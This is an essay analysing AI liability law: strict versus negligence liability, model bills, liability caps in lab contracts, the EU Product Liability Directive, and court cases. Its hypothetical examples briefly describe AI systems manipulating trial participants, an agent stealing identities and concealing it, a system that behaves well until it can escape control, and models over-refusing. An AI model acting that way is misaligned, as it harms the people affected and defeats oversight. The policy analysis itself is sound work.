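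Even a large lab is judgment-proof against a big enough disaster. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance coverage. Weil proposes that when a small accident reveals a risk of a much larger one, the developer should pay punitive damages, which courts already award on top of compensation to the victim.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, unable to find enough volunteers, manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, and punitive damages would add a charge for the danger that a deceptive system might have done something far worse.

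The charges add up to enough only if near misses are common. Suppose a court can collect at most $10 billion from a lab in one case. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the lab can face charges of up to $10 trillion per catastrophe. With only ten near misses, the limit is $100 billion, which is too little for the worst cases. Weil uses the same two ratios and accepts that the method fails if warnings are rare. This limitation is serious because Weil also describes a system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control, and such a system might give no warning.

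Courts would also have to estimate the size of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and Weil wants safety researchers to develop methods for this. More importantly for alignment, Weil concedes that liability won't produce enough shared research. A lab that pays only for its own accidents gains little from a discovery that makes its competitors' models safer, so Weil also recommends prizes and subsidies. Ramakrishnan (2026) is more critical and considers after-the-fact liability alone inadequate and in some respects perverse.

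The legal scholar Keith Porcaro made a similar proposal in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), after OpenAI's models broke into outside organisations' systems during testing in July 2026. Victims could claim the full sum from either the company that hosts a model or the one that uses it. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved this kind of liability for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, so the doctrine is a poor fit for stolen data.

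### A bill for catastrophes only

Legislatures could make developers strictly liable without waiting for the courts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and make developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of fault or defect.

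The bill applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and control a general-purpose model capable of causing a catastrophe. Harm counts as catastrophic if it involves at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and injuries caused by one developer's models within twelve months count together, even if the accidents are unrelated.

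A developer could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful, or that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. It could still argue that its contribution was too remote to have caused the harm. If several frontier developers had worked on the model, each would owe victims the full amount, and they would then divide the cost by contribution. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, would be liable for five years if any version of the model caused a foreseeable catastrophe.

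The Future of Life Institute's bill would exempt operators from its liability rules unless they belonged to the same corporate group as the developer, but they would remain liable under other laws. The institute justifies the exemption by pointing to contracts in which developers push liability onto smaller firms that can do little to test or fix the model. The bill would void any promise by an outside company to cover a developer's liability under it.

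Developers could still raise their prices to cover the expected damages, but this would not remove their incentive to prevent accidents. A lab that prevents an accident avoids paying the damages, so its investment no longer has to be visible to customers to pay off.

The bill would rarely apply to everyday automated decisions. The bank's 200 wrong refusals cost €1 million a year, which would be far below the threshold even if a court counted lost deposits as property damage. For such cases, the Future of Life Institute has a companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), which would classify frontier models as products and let victims claim from companies across the supply chain. Under that bill, the electrician would again have to prove a defect.

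The main bill also leaves Weil's problem of scale unsolved. It does not require developers to carry insurance and has no punitive damages for near misses, so the incentive it creates weakens once damages exceed what a lab owns. Its thresholds also produce an odd result, because a developer whose models killed 99 people in a year would owe nothing under the bill, but one more death would make it liable for all 100.

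Some developers have instead supported legislation that would limit their liability. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes a 2026 proposal with similar thresholds for death and property damage. A developer would not be liable for harm above those thresholds if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A lab would then have a reason to publish the documents, but much less reason to do more than it promised in them.

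### What operators control

One objection to developer liability is that the developer does not control how others use its model. A bank using the model, for example, decides which data to give it, how to adapt it, and whether an employee reads the refusals. If the developer pays for every mistake, the bank has little reason to do any of this well, and even a careful developer may have to pay for its customers' mistakes.

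One argument for making the developer liable is that operators will become less able to prevent harm. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports earlier research in which the operator's ability to reduce harm shrinks as models become more autonomous, or as developers know more about them than operators do. This argument applies better to an agent that works alone for days than to a credit model that a bank has adapted.

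A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, SB 358, would make the developer liable only as a last resort. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The victims could hold the developer liable if a human who behaved this way would be liable, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would therefore not have to pay for an operator's obvious carelessness. But the victims would have to show that the others were not at fault, which a simple strict liability rule would not require.

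Another possibility is to make developers and operators jointly liable. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes this for systems that keep changing in response to users, since fixing them often takes work by both companies. Developers could not use contracts to pass their duty to correct unlawful results to operators. However, an operator that adapts an open model for its own purposes would be liable first for the risks this creates.

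De Chiara and colleagues expect shared liability to bring part of the benefit of making either party fully liable, but it can also do worse than both. In their example with a baseline accuracy of 0.5, if the doctor and the developer each owe half of the damages, the doctor stops checking because her share is too small to make it worthwhile. The developer raises accuracy only to 0.57, because preventing harm saves it only half of the damages. The chance of harm is then 6.5%, compared with 1.5% if the doctor owes everything and 5.5% if the developer does. Raising the doctor's share to 60% makes her check again, but her checks prevent so many of the developer's losses that it improves accuracy only to 0.51.

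In this example, making the developer liable only if the operator has checked the output lowers the chance of harm to 1.4% and produces a higher combined value than either simple rule. The doctor checks because she would otherwise have to pay, and the developer pays for the errors she misses. The developer still does little, raising accuracy from 0.50 to 0.53. Once the model is so accurate that doctors no longer check it, the developer owes nothing and stops investing, so De Chiara and colleagues prefer unconditional developer liability at that stage.

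The conditional rule is also hard for courts to apply. They have to know whether the doctor checked the advice and, if her reputation gives her little reason to be careful, what she found. If they can verify only that she checked, she can discover a hallucination, operate anyway and leave the developer liable. A bank could similarly avoid liability by having an employee click through a thousand refusals an hour.

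## The case against relying on strict liability at all

Bertolini and Weil disagree about who should pay, but both would make somebody pay without proof of fault. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would instead keep negligence as the basis of liability for AI and adapt it. He also thinks no liability rule can be the main protection against the worst harms, and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' safety work before anyone gets hurt.

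### A firm that can lose only $5 billion

Ramakrishnan illustrates the judgment-proof problem with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. The table shows what each would cost the firm and society, in millions of dollars. An expected loss is the size of the loss times its probability.

| Safety regime | Price | Chance of disaster | Firm's expected loss | Firm's total cost | Expected harm to society | Society's total cost |
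|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | 60 | 2,000 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 75 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 205 | 200 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the firm buys only the basic safety regime. The advanced regime would save society $1 billion, but it costs the firm $40 million more and saves it only $25 million. The comprehensive regime is best for society but would cost the firm more than having no safety measures at all. The firm would choose the advanced regime only if it had more than $8 billion to lose, and the comprehensive regime only if it had more than $37.5 billion to lose.

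Strict liability also stops deterring further damage once the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, one with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and the other with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. If the second is more profitable, strict liability gives the developer no reason to prefer the first, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

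Negligence might do better because a careful firm owes nothing. If courts would clear a firm that had adopted the advanced regime, adopting it would cost the firm $50 million in total, while the basic regime would still cost $60 million, so the firm would choose the advanced one. But if courts always found the basic regime negligent, the firm would upgrade only if it thought it had at least a 60% chance of being cleared afterwards.

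Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the firm a significant incentive to adopt both of the better regimes, but his numbers support this only for the advanced one. A court that compared costs with benefits would require the comprehensive regime, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one but prevents another $800 million of expected harm. The firm would not spend $200 million to avoid liability when it could get by for $60 million, so it would go back to the basic regime and accept the risk of liability. A firm would meet the court's standard only if it had more than $30 billion to lose, which is not much less than it would need under strict liability. In this example, negligence therefore helps most when courts require only the advanced regime, even though the comprehensive one is worth its cost.

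He also argues that strict liability could weaken lawyers' influence inside a company, which may matter as much as the arithmetic. Under negligence, lawyers can tell the company's leaders that following the best safety practices may save it from ruin. They lose that argument under strict liability, and more of the decisions may fall to businesspeople and programmers who worry less about risk.

A developer may also become more reckless after a disaster. If it expects to lose everything in court, it has little reason to be careful and may rush development in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule weakens this temptation, since the developer might still win the case and further recklessness would look bad to a jury. But he doesn't think any liability rule removes it.

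Weil's answer to insolvency includes both punitive damages and required insurance. In a talk announced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he proposed that the required coverage rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. If the firm in the example had to carry $35 billion of insurance on top of its own assets, the comprehensive regime would become worth buying, provided the insurer lowered the premium in full proportion to the risk.

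Insolvency is a more serious problem when the operator is liable. Suppose the same disaster is equally likely to happen at any of 100 operators, each with $50 million to lose. The basic regime costs $10 million but would be worth only $500,000 to all of them together. A negligence rule would not justify the expense either, because even complete protection from liability would be worth only $1 million to them. For catastrophes, strict operator liability would therefore achieve almost nothing without some form of developer liability or regulation. The argument does not apply to a solvent bank that pays for wrong loan refusals.

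### Whether a court can fault the release itself

Weil objected to negligence mainly because courts would not question whether a lab should have released its system at all. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some harm will come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". A court can't blame the lab for omitting a precaution if no precaution would have worked.

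Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Courts have reasoned this way about other risks. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ground, a judge wrote that people shouldn't play there at all if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk.

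He accepts that courts leave some risky choices alone, such as a driver's decision to take a longer route for the view. But he attributes this partly to the social acceptance of driving, and he sees no similar norm under which unpredictable behaviour would excuse the release of a dangerous AI system. A lab that used unpredictability as a defence would invite punitive damages. He found no case of a developer trying it. When the family of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, for example, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and built in safeguards.

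This shows that negligence can reach a release decision, but not that it often will. A drug that nobody should take is an easy case. A frontier model that helps millions of people but has a small chance of causing a disaster is much harder, and Weil's prediction that courts will stick to familiar precautions seems plausible there. The lawsuits so far are a weak test of that prediction, because lawyers can easily identify safeguards missing from a chatbot that encourages suicide. Ramakrishnan also suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, so that fear of lawsuits doesn't keep useful capabilities off the market. Early dismissals would sometimes stop a jury from considering the decision to release a model.

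Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about causation. Under negligence, the victim must show both that a lab tested too little and that more testing would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks the opacity of AI models will often make the second impossible to prove. Ramakrishnan answers that courts tend to relax the requirement to prove causation when the defendant was clearly careless. For instance, when a company fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning.

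An operator's decision to automate is the equivalent of a developer's decision to release a model. Negligence looks weaker here, by Ramakrishnan's own reasoning about social norms. Once most banks let models decide on small loans, a court is likely to treat automating these decisions as it treats driving, and ask only how carefully the electrician's bank did it.

### What negligence would leave uncovered

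The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" when the evidence is inside a few labs. Several legal scholars think this exaggerates the difficulty. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, point out that courts can judge whether a company behaved reasonably, or whether a design was defective, without knowing how the model reached its output. Ramakrishnan compares this to suing an employer over a badly supervised worker, where the court can look at training and accident records without understanding the worker's brain.

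He would also make negligence easier for victims to prove. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had been careful. Because negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses, he would extend it to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as defrauding a customer.

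These changes would probably not help the electrician. Turning down a loan application by mistake is not fraud, and hardly an egregious malfunction. Under negligence, the bank would usually pay nothing for such errors and so would have no damages to pass on to the developer. For small, frequent mistakes, the choice between negligence and strict liability largely determines whether any liability cost could reach the developer.

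Other scholars object mainly to one rule for all AI systems. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, notes that an AI-enabled treadmill is less risky than an AI demolition robot. Henderson favours negligence and product liability in general, with special legislation where a catastrophe is possible. Abraham and Sharkey also want different rules for different uses, including strict liability for some. Neither objection rules out strict operator liability limited to a list of high-risk systems, which Bertolini proposes.

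### Benefits that nobody pays the developer for

Ramakrishnan's broadest objection is that strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, although it receives only part of the benefit it creates. Suppose a developer lets a university adapt its model to diagnose rare diseases, and the university's carelessness leads to a wrong diagnosis. If the developer had to pay, it might stop sharing models with universities, and patients with rare diseases would no longer benefit from them.

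Strict liability could also make a model too cautious. Suppose a developer must pay whenever someone uses its model's answers about safe doses of a common medicine to harm themselves. The developer then has a reason to make the model refuse such questions far more often than is good for the public. These refusals are a form of conservative deployment, so strict liability could increase alignment investment as defined here while making the model worse for most users.

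Weil would use subsidies to account for benefits to others that developers aren't paid for. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't change a developer's reason to have its system refuse a particular question, because the developer receives the subsidy whether or not the system answers. The subsidy would have to reward specific answers in specific situations, and he doubts that any government could run such a scheme. A negligence rule avoids the problem in principle, since a court can consider the benefits to others when it decides whether the developer acted reasonably.

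Strict operator liability would avoid part of this objection. In the example, the university would pay for its own carelessness, and the developer could keep sharing the model. But the university would also have to pay when a careful, plausible diagnosis turned out to be wrong, while most of the benefit of correct ones would go to patients. The university might give up on the tool even if the tool outperformed its doctors.

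### Paying for insurance twice

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability can burden the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a delivery robot breaks someone's leg. The victim's health insurance already covers the hospital bill. If the robot's owner is strictly liable, the owner's liability insurance covers the same bill, and the public pays both premiums, one directly and the other through the price of deliveries.

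Businesses already carry some of this double cover under negligence, but strict liability would add much more. Geistfeld allows that it might also reduce accidents, but argues that people would still be worse off if the added safety were worth less to them than the added cost of insurance. Whether the safety would be worth less is an empirical question that his argument can't settle.

Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, sees the same overlap differently. Health and disability insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products, so consumers have no financial reason to avoid those products or demand safer ones. Logue therefore supports no-fault liability for both manufacturers and deployers when AI causes physical injury. He opposes it for AI financial advice, because much of the loss comes from market movements, which hit many customers at once and no adviser can control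 or insure.

Geistfeld's argument applies whether the developer or the operator is liable, since either would buy liability insurance. Its strength depends much more on the kind of harm. An injured pedestrian probably has health insurance, but hardly anyone insures against being wrongly refused a loan. The bank's liability insurance would not duplicate any cover the electrician already had, so the objection is weakest for the automated decisions that strict operator liability would mostly concern.

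### Lawsuits and missing products

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, bases his objection on American history. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, judges and scholars expanded liability in the mid-20th century to start a "race to the top" on safety, with insurance spreading the cost. Ball thinks the plan failed. Malpractice premiums rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, many vaccine makers closed or left the American market, and towns that couldn't get insurance removed diving boards from their pools. Victims had reason to sue whoever was richest, and a few won large sums while most got nothing.

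Ball fears the same could happen to software, which has largely escaped such lawsuits because developers disclaim liability in their contracts. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he warns that lawsuits could bring the industry's dynamism to a "dramatic halt". He also thinks liability does little about catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs.

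His history is a better argument against American tort law as a whole than against strict liability in particular, since he reports that judges also expanded negligence in the same period. He had to correct his first essay because guidance from 1998 moved design defects to a test closer to negligence. He also concedes that nobody can say how many lives strict liability saved.

Ball considers several alternatives. Developers could accept a regulator in return for protection from lawsuits, or courts could protect companies that follow the industry's best practices. He prefers to have AI systems negotiate a contract for each business customer, in which the developer would cover a larger share of a florist's losses than of a hospital's. The contracts would also compensate third parties, and developers would be protected from tort claims.

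Strict operator liability is consistent with some of this argument. Ball objects that under the old reforms, courts overrode what buyers and sellers had agreed. A rule that makes the bank pay the electrician can leave the bank's contract with the lab alone, but that also lets developers keep their disclaimers. The litigation costs would fall first on businesses that use AI, which might then use less of it.

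### Rules in advance

Arba Kokalari's argument that the AI Act provides enough rules had supporters in the European Parliament in 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that Andreas Schwab, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, backed dropping the AI Liability Directive and wanted more time to see how the AI Act worked. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member of the more right-wing Conservatives and Reformists, called the directive "premature and unnecessary", according to a later Euronews report (2025). In May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee recommended rejecting the directive because it considered it redundant given the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*.

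The centre-right was divided. Axel Voss, from Schwab's own party, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", and he and the Socialist Brando Benifei later asked the Commission to revive the directive, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. Members who thought even this fault-based directive went too far would presumably also reject strict operator liability. But their objection is to duplicated rules, and, as Benifei pointed out, the AI Act's fines do not compensate anyone.

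The standard objection to regulation is that officials know less about AI than developers do, and that the technology changes faster than the rules. Weil adds that experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to set an acceptable level of risk in advance and may easily make it far too lax or too strict. Under liability, what a company pays depends on the harm that actually occurs. Companies also have little reason to do more than a rule requires.

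Ramakrishnan held a similar view in 2024, when he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature because dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, and that tort law was the better tool. He changed his mind as those capabilities began to emerge. In June 2026, for instance, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. He now thinks the concentration of knowledge in a few labs makes outside checks more urgent, partly because liability can discourage labs from looking for dangers.

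The regulation he wants would depend less on officials knowing the right answer. The law would require labs to investigate and reduce their risks, and would give independent parties the power to check whether the labs were doing so competently. That should stay useful longer than a list of approved techniques, though the independent parties would still need expertise that is scarce outside the industry. He would keep tort law as a backstop in case regulators are incompetent or too close to the companies. He also suggests making directors personally liable if their company causes a catastrophe without having hired independent investigators. Directors couldn't pay for the catastrophe either, but their own money would be at risk as well as the company's.

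If developers know best how to make a model safe, that is a reason to prefer developer liability to regulation, but not to prefer strict operator liability. A bank that buys a model probably knows less about its inner workings than a specialized regulator would. Operator liability can make use of the developer's knowledge only if the cost of the damages the bank pays somehow reaches the developer, while a regulator can give the developer orders directly.

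## Whether contracts carry the cost to the developer

A bank's contract with the lab largely determines whether it can recover the compensation it has paid its borrowers. The biggest labs publish their standard terms, so readers can estimate what the bank would get.

### What the bank could claim back

If the bank bought its model directly from Anthropic, the lab that makes Claude, it would struggle to show that the lab had broken any promise under the *Commercial Terms of Service* as they stood in November 2026. Anthropic supplies outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty of accuracy. The customer has to judge whether the outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them.

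Even if the bank found a breach, it might have to argue that the compensation it paid was a direct loss, because the terms exclude indirect and consequential losses. Any remaining claim would be subject to a *liability cap*, a contract term that limits how much one party can recover from the other. Anthropic's cap equals the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and it covers claims for negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract.

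OpenAI has kept the same 12-month cap in its *Business Terms*, in the services agreement that replaced them in May 2025, and in a version dated January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms and summarizes them by machine. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which Anthropic's terms do not do. OpenAI also warrants there that its services will match their documentation. This warranty would help the bank a lot if the documentation gave an error rate for credit decisions, but OpenAI declines to guarantee that outputs are accurate.

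A cap does more than reduce the amount the bank recovers. Suppose the bank pays the lab 50 cents for each of its 100,000 applications a year, or €50,000, and can claim under the contract for wrong refusals up to the cap. As before, the present model makes 200 errors costing €5,000 each, and a better-tested version would make 100.

| Liability cap | Lab pays for 200 errors | Lab pays for 100 errors | Lab's saving from the better version |
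|---|---|---|---|
| €50,000 (one year's fees) | €50,000 | €50,000 | 0 |
| €500,000 (ten years' fees) | €500,000 | €500,000 | 0 |
| €750,000 | €750,000 | €500,000 | €250,000 |
| €1 million or more | €1,000,000 | €500,000 | €500,000 |

With the standard cap, the lab saves nothing until the model makes fewer than ten errors a year. A bank that negotiated a cap ten times as high would get half its money back, but the lab would still have no reason to halve the errors, because it would owe €500,000 either way. A cap encourages a safety improvement only if it is higher than the damages that would remain afterward.

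The bank could still reward safety by paying more for the better model, which saves it €500,000 a year however little it can recover. The labs' standard terms make this harder. A guaranteed low error rate would give the bank a reason to believe in an improvement it can't see, but the labs disclaim such guarantees. Their list prices also don't depend on how much harm a customer's system does, so a customer on standard terms can reward safety only by choosing a different model.

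Such terms are common among AI vendors. In March 2025 the contract-data company TermScout, working with Stanford's CodeX centre, reported that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and 33% covered customers against intellectual-property claims. Only 17% promised that their product would match its documentation. Some of this is normal for software contracts. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* counts such an exclusion at 292 of the 352 online platforms it tracks, many of which don't sell AI. The clauses therefore don't prove that labs consider their models dangerous, but they do show that a strict liability rule for operators would apply alongside contracts already written to keep the cost with the customer.

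### Who gets to negotiate

A small firm accepts these terms by clicking a button or by starting to use the service. Anthropic can change them by posting new ones 30 days in advance, or immediately if the law has changed. If a legislature introduced strict operator liability, the labs could probably revise their standard terms before any victim collected damages.

A large bank has more options than a small business such as a florist. Anthropic's terms allow negotiated changes if both sides sign them, and OpenAI sells to some customers through an order form that can contain individual terms. These agreements are rarely public, so it is hard to know whether big customers obtain higher liability caps, guarantees of accuracy or cover for harm to third parties. The published terms are therefore a good guide only to what small customers get.

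Large operators are better placed than small ones to pass liability costs back to the developer. A large bank has enough cases to notice a change in the error rate, can compensate its victims in full, and buys enough that the lab would take a threat to leave seriously. If such banks negotiated real cover for their liability and the lab improved the model it sells to everyone, a small operator such as a florist would benefit too. But the lab could instead give the bank a discount or a specially adapted model, which would not help the florist.

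A customer often has no contract with the lab because it buys through a software firm. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements that bind customers to Anthropic's terms and repeat Anthropic's warning against relying on unchecked outputs. IPsoft, a seller of business software, went further in its December 2024 terms, which told customers to verify outputs themselves and did not cover them against claims that AI output infringes someone's rights. The electrician's bank might therefore have to recover its money from a software firm with few assets, which would then have to claim against the lab under a cap based on its own fees.

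### When the customer covers the lab

Contracts can also move costs from the developer to the operator. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires customers to indemnify it against third-party claims related to the applications they build. If the electrician found a legal ground for suing OpenAI directly, OpenAI could require the bank to pay. The 12-month cap would not limit the amount, because it doesn't apply to indemnities.

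Anthropic asks somewhat less of its customers. They have to cover claims related to the data they put in and to uses that break its rules, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, misconduct or violation of the law. A loan application is data that the bank puts in, so a court that read the clause broadly could still apply it to the electrician's case.

These clauses weaken the case for suing the developer, at least for harms that the customer can afford. If a legislature made the lab liable for wrong loan refusals, the bank would still end up paying unless the law voided the indemnity, as the Future of Life Institute's bill would do for catastrophes. But if the bank went bankrupt, the lab would have to pay whatever the bank could not. A rule that makes the lab liable, combined with an indemnity from the operator, therefore works much like Hay and Spier's residual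 liability.

The terms for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, place even more responsibility on the customer. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, users are responsible for their agents' actions, including purchases, and must supervise the agents as closely as the task requires. According to ConductAtlas, Google changed its cloud terms in October 2026 so that customers must also indemnify it for breaches involving AI agents. The labs' terms rely on human supervision, but supporters of developer liability argue that operators lose control as agents become more autonomous.

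### Why labs make an exception for copyright

The main exception to these one-sided terms is intellectual property. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies had promised to protect business customers against claims that AI output infringed others' rights, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. The promises come with exceptions and generally don't extend to users of free versions. Google Cloud covers claims about both its training data and the model's output, and customers get this protection without renegotiating.

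De Chiara and colleagues suggested that Microsoft's pledge might commit the company to preventing infringement. A similar pledge could work for other kinds of harm. For example, a developer could spend $600,000 on testing that would cut each of its 100 customers' yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 2% to 1%. If it promised to cover all of these losses, it could expect to pay $2 million a year without the testing and $1 million with it. It would test even if no customer could see the result, because it would keep the saving. Customers would only have to read the promise and believe that the developer could pay.

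The promise also makes customers less careful. If they stopped checking the model's output and the chance of a loss rose from 1% back to 2%, the developer would pay $2 million in claims on top of $600,000 for testing. Labs attach conditions to their copyright cover to deal with this problem. OpenAI withdraws its protection if the customer disabled, ignored or failed to use its safety features, or should have known that the output was infringing. Microsoft likewise made its 2023 pledge conditional on customers using the filters built into its products. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* includes a Google clause that ends the cover for output a customer keeps using after the rights holder complains.

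A lab could offer similar terms for wrong decisions, for example by covering a bank that kept the recommended settings and had an employee review a sample of loan refusals. Labs have good commercial reasons to leave this out of their standard terms. A lab chooses its training data, so it can do more about infringement than its customers can, and the same legal question comes up for all of them. The harm from a wrong loan decision depends much more on the bank's data and procedures, which the lab can't see. A flaw in a widely used model could also cause losses at thousands of customers in the same week.

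It is hard to tell how much the copyright pledges have changed what developers do, because copyright owners could already sue Microsoft and the labs directly. The companies therefore had reasons to build filters before they promised customers anything. The pledges are better evidence that labs will accept a customer's liability to help sales than that accepting it makes them invest. Strict operator liability might also create demand for broader pledges, since a bank facing €1 million a year in claims would value them far more than it does today.

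### A European route around the contract

These terms don't bind the electrician, who never agreed to them, so she can sue the lab if the law gives her a claim. Some victims in the European Union will soon have one, because national governments have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into their own law. The directive covers products that come onto the market after that date.

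The directive treats software as a product. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) explains that a company that develops an AI agent, or sells one under its own brand, counts as its manufacturer and is liable for harm caused by a defect, even if it wasn't at fault. A contract can't exclude or limit that liability towards the victim. The maker of a defective component, which can be software, is also liable. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer too.

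Suppose a software firm builds a dosing assistant on a lab's model and sells it to a clinic, where it recommends far too much of a drug. The injured patient could claim the full amount from the software firm or, if a defect in the model made the assistant defective, from the lab. The patient has to prove the defect, but the court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The lab would avoid liability if it could show that the fault lay in the software firm's design or instructions. The clinic, as the operator, would be liable under the directive only if it had modified the assistant.

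This gives labs a direct reason to prevent injuries, and their contracts with customers can't remove it. How the businesses then divide the loss among themselves is less settled. Under national law, a company that has paid the victim can seek recourse from others who are liable for the same damage. The directive allows a manufacturer to waive recourse against a micro or small enterprise that supplied defective software. That protects start-ups, but a frontier lab would be much too big to qualify. National courts would have to decide whether a 12-month cap limits the software firm's claim against a larger supplier.

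The directive does not help the electrician, however, because a lost deposit is a purely financial loss. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used professionally. It also excludes discrimination and invasions of privacy that cause no other damage. Most of the harm from automated decisions about loans, jobs and benefits is of these excluded kinds. The directive will therefore test developer liability for medical software and household robots, but hardly at all for the decisions that strict operator liability would mostly concern.

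ActuIA contrasts the directive with a warning from JPMorgan Chase on 13 October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will have to bear any losses. The warning is about agents that customers choose and let into their accounts, not the bank's own AI, so the customer is closer to being the operator than the bank is. If strict operator liability covered private users, a person whose shopping agent harmed a stranger could be liable too, with far less power than a bank to make the developer pay.

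### What two courts have done

Plaintiffs can also try to hold a supplier liable under American discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that screening software from Workday, which sells personnel systems to employers, rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not an employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the main discrimination claims to go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, since they had delegated the task of rejecting applicants to its software. A supplier of spreadsheets would not be an agent in this sense, because a spreadsheet doesn't take part in the decision.

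In May 2025 the judge let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither found that Workday had discriminated against anyone. But the case already shows that victims may be able to sue the vendor directly, and that they can combine many small claims without relying on an operator to do it.

The theory applies more easily to Workday than it would to a lab, because Workday sells a product for screening applicants, while a lab that supplies a general-purpose model may not know that a customer uses it to reject people. In the bank example, Workday is more like the software firm that built the loan product than like the lab. That firm could try to pass its losses on to the lab, but it would face the same caps and disclaimers as the bank.

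In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the operator liable for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot wrongly said that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's information. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

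The tribunal found Air Canada negligent, not strictly liable, because it had failed to take reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is ordinary negligence law and suggests that an operator can't avoid responsibility by treating its chatbot as a separate party. The case is less helpful on whether operators can pass the cost to developers. No airline would start a dispute with a software supplier over C$812, and a single complaint gives it little bargaining power. The airline's cheapest response is to correct the chatbot's instructions or link to the right page, neither of which changes the underlying model.

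### Models that nobody sells

All of these routes depend on the operator paying a supplier. But a bank can also download an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published its weights, and run it on its own computers. The bank usually pays the developer nothing, so it can't ask for a discount or threaten to take its money elsewhere. A liability cap set at 12 months' fees would be zero, and the licences for such models generally disclaim all warranties and liability.

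The voluntary indemnities don't fill the gap either. Google Cloud's list of AI services covered by its additional indemnity includes Google's Gemini models but not Gemma, its family of open-weight models. The revised directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in the product, and can't use the directive to recover the money from the volunteers who wrote the software.

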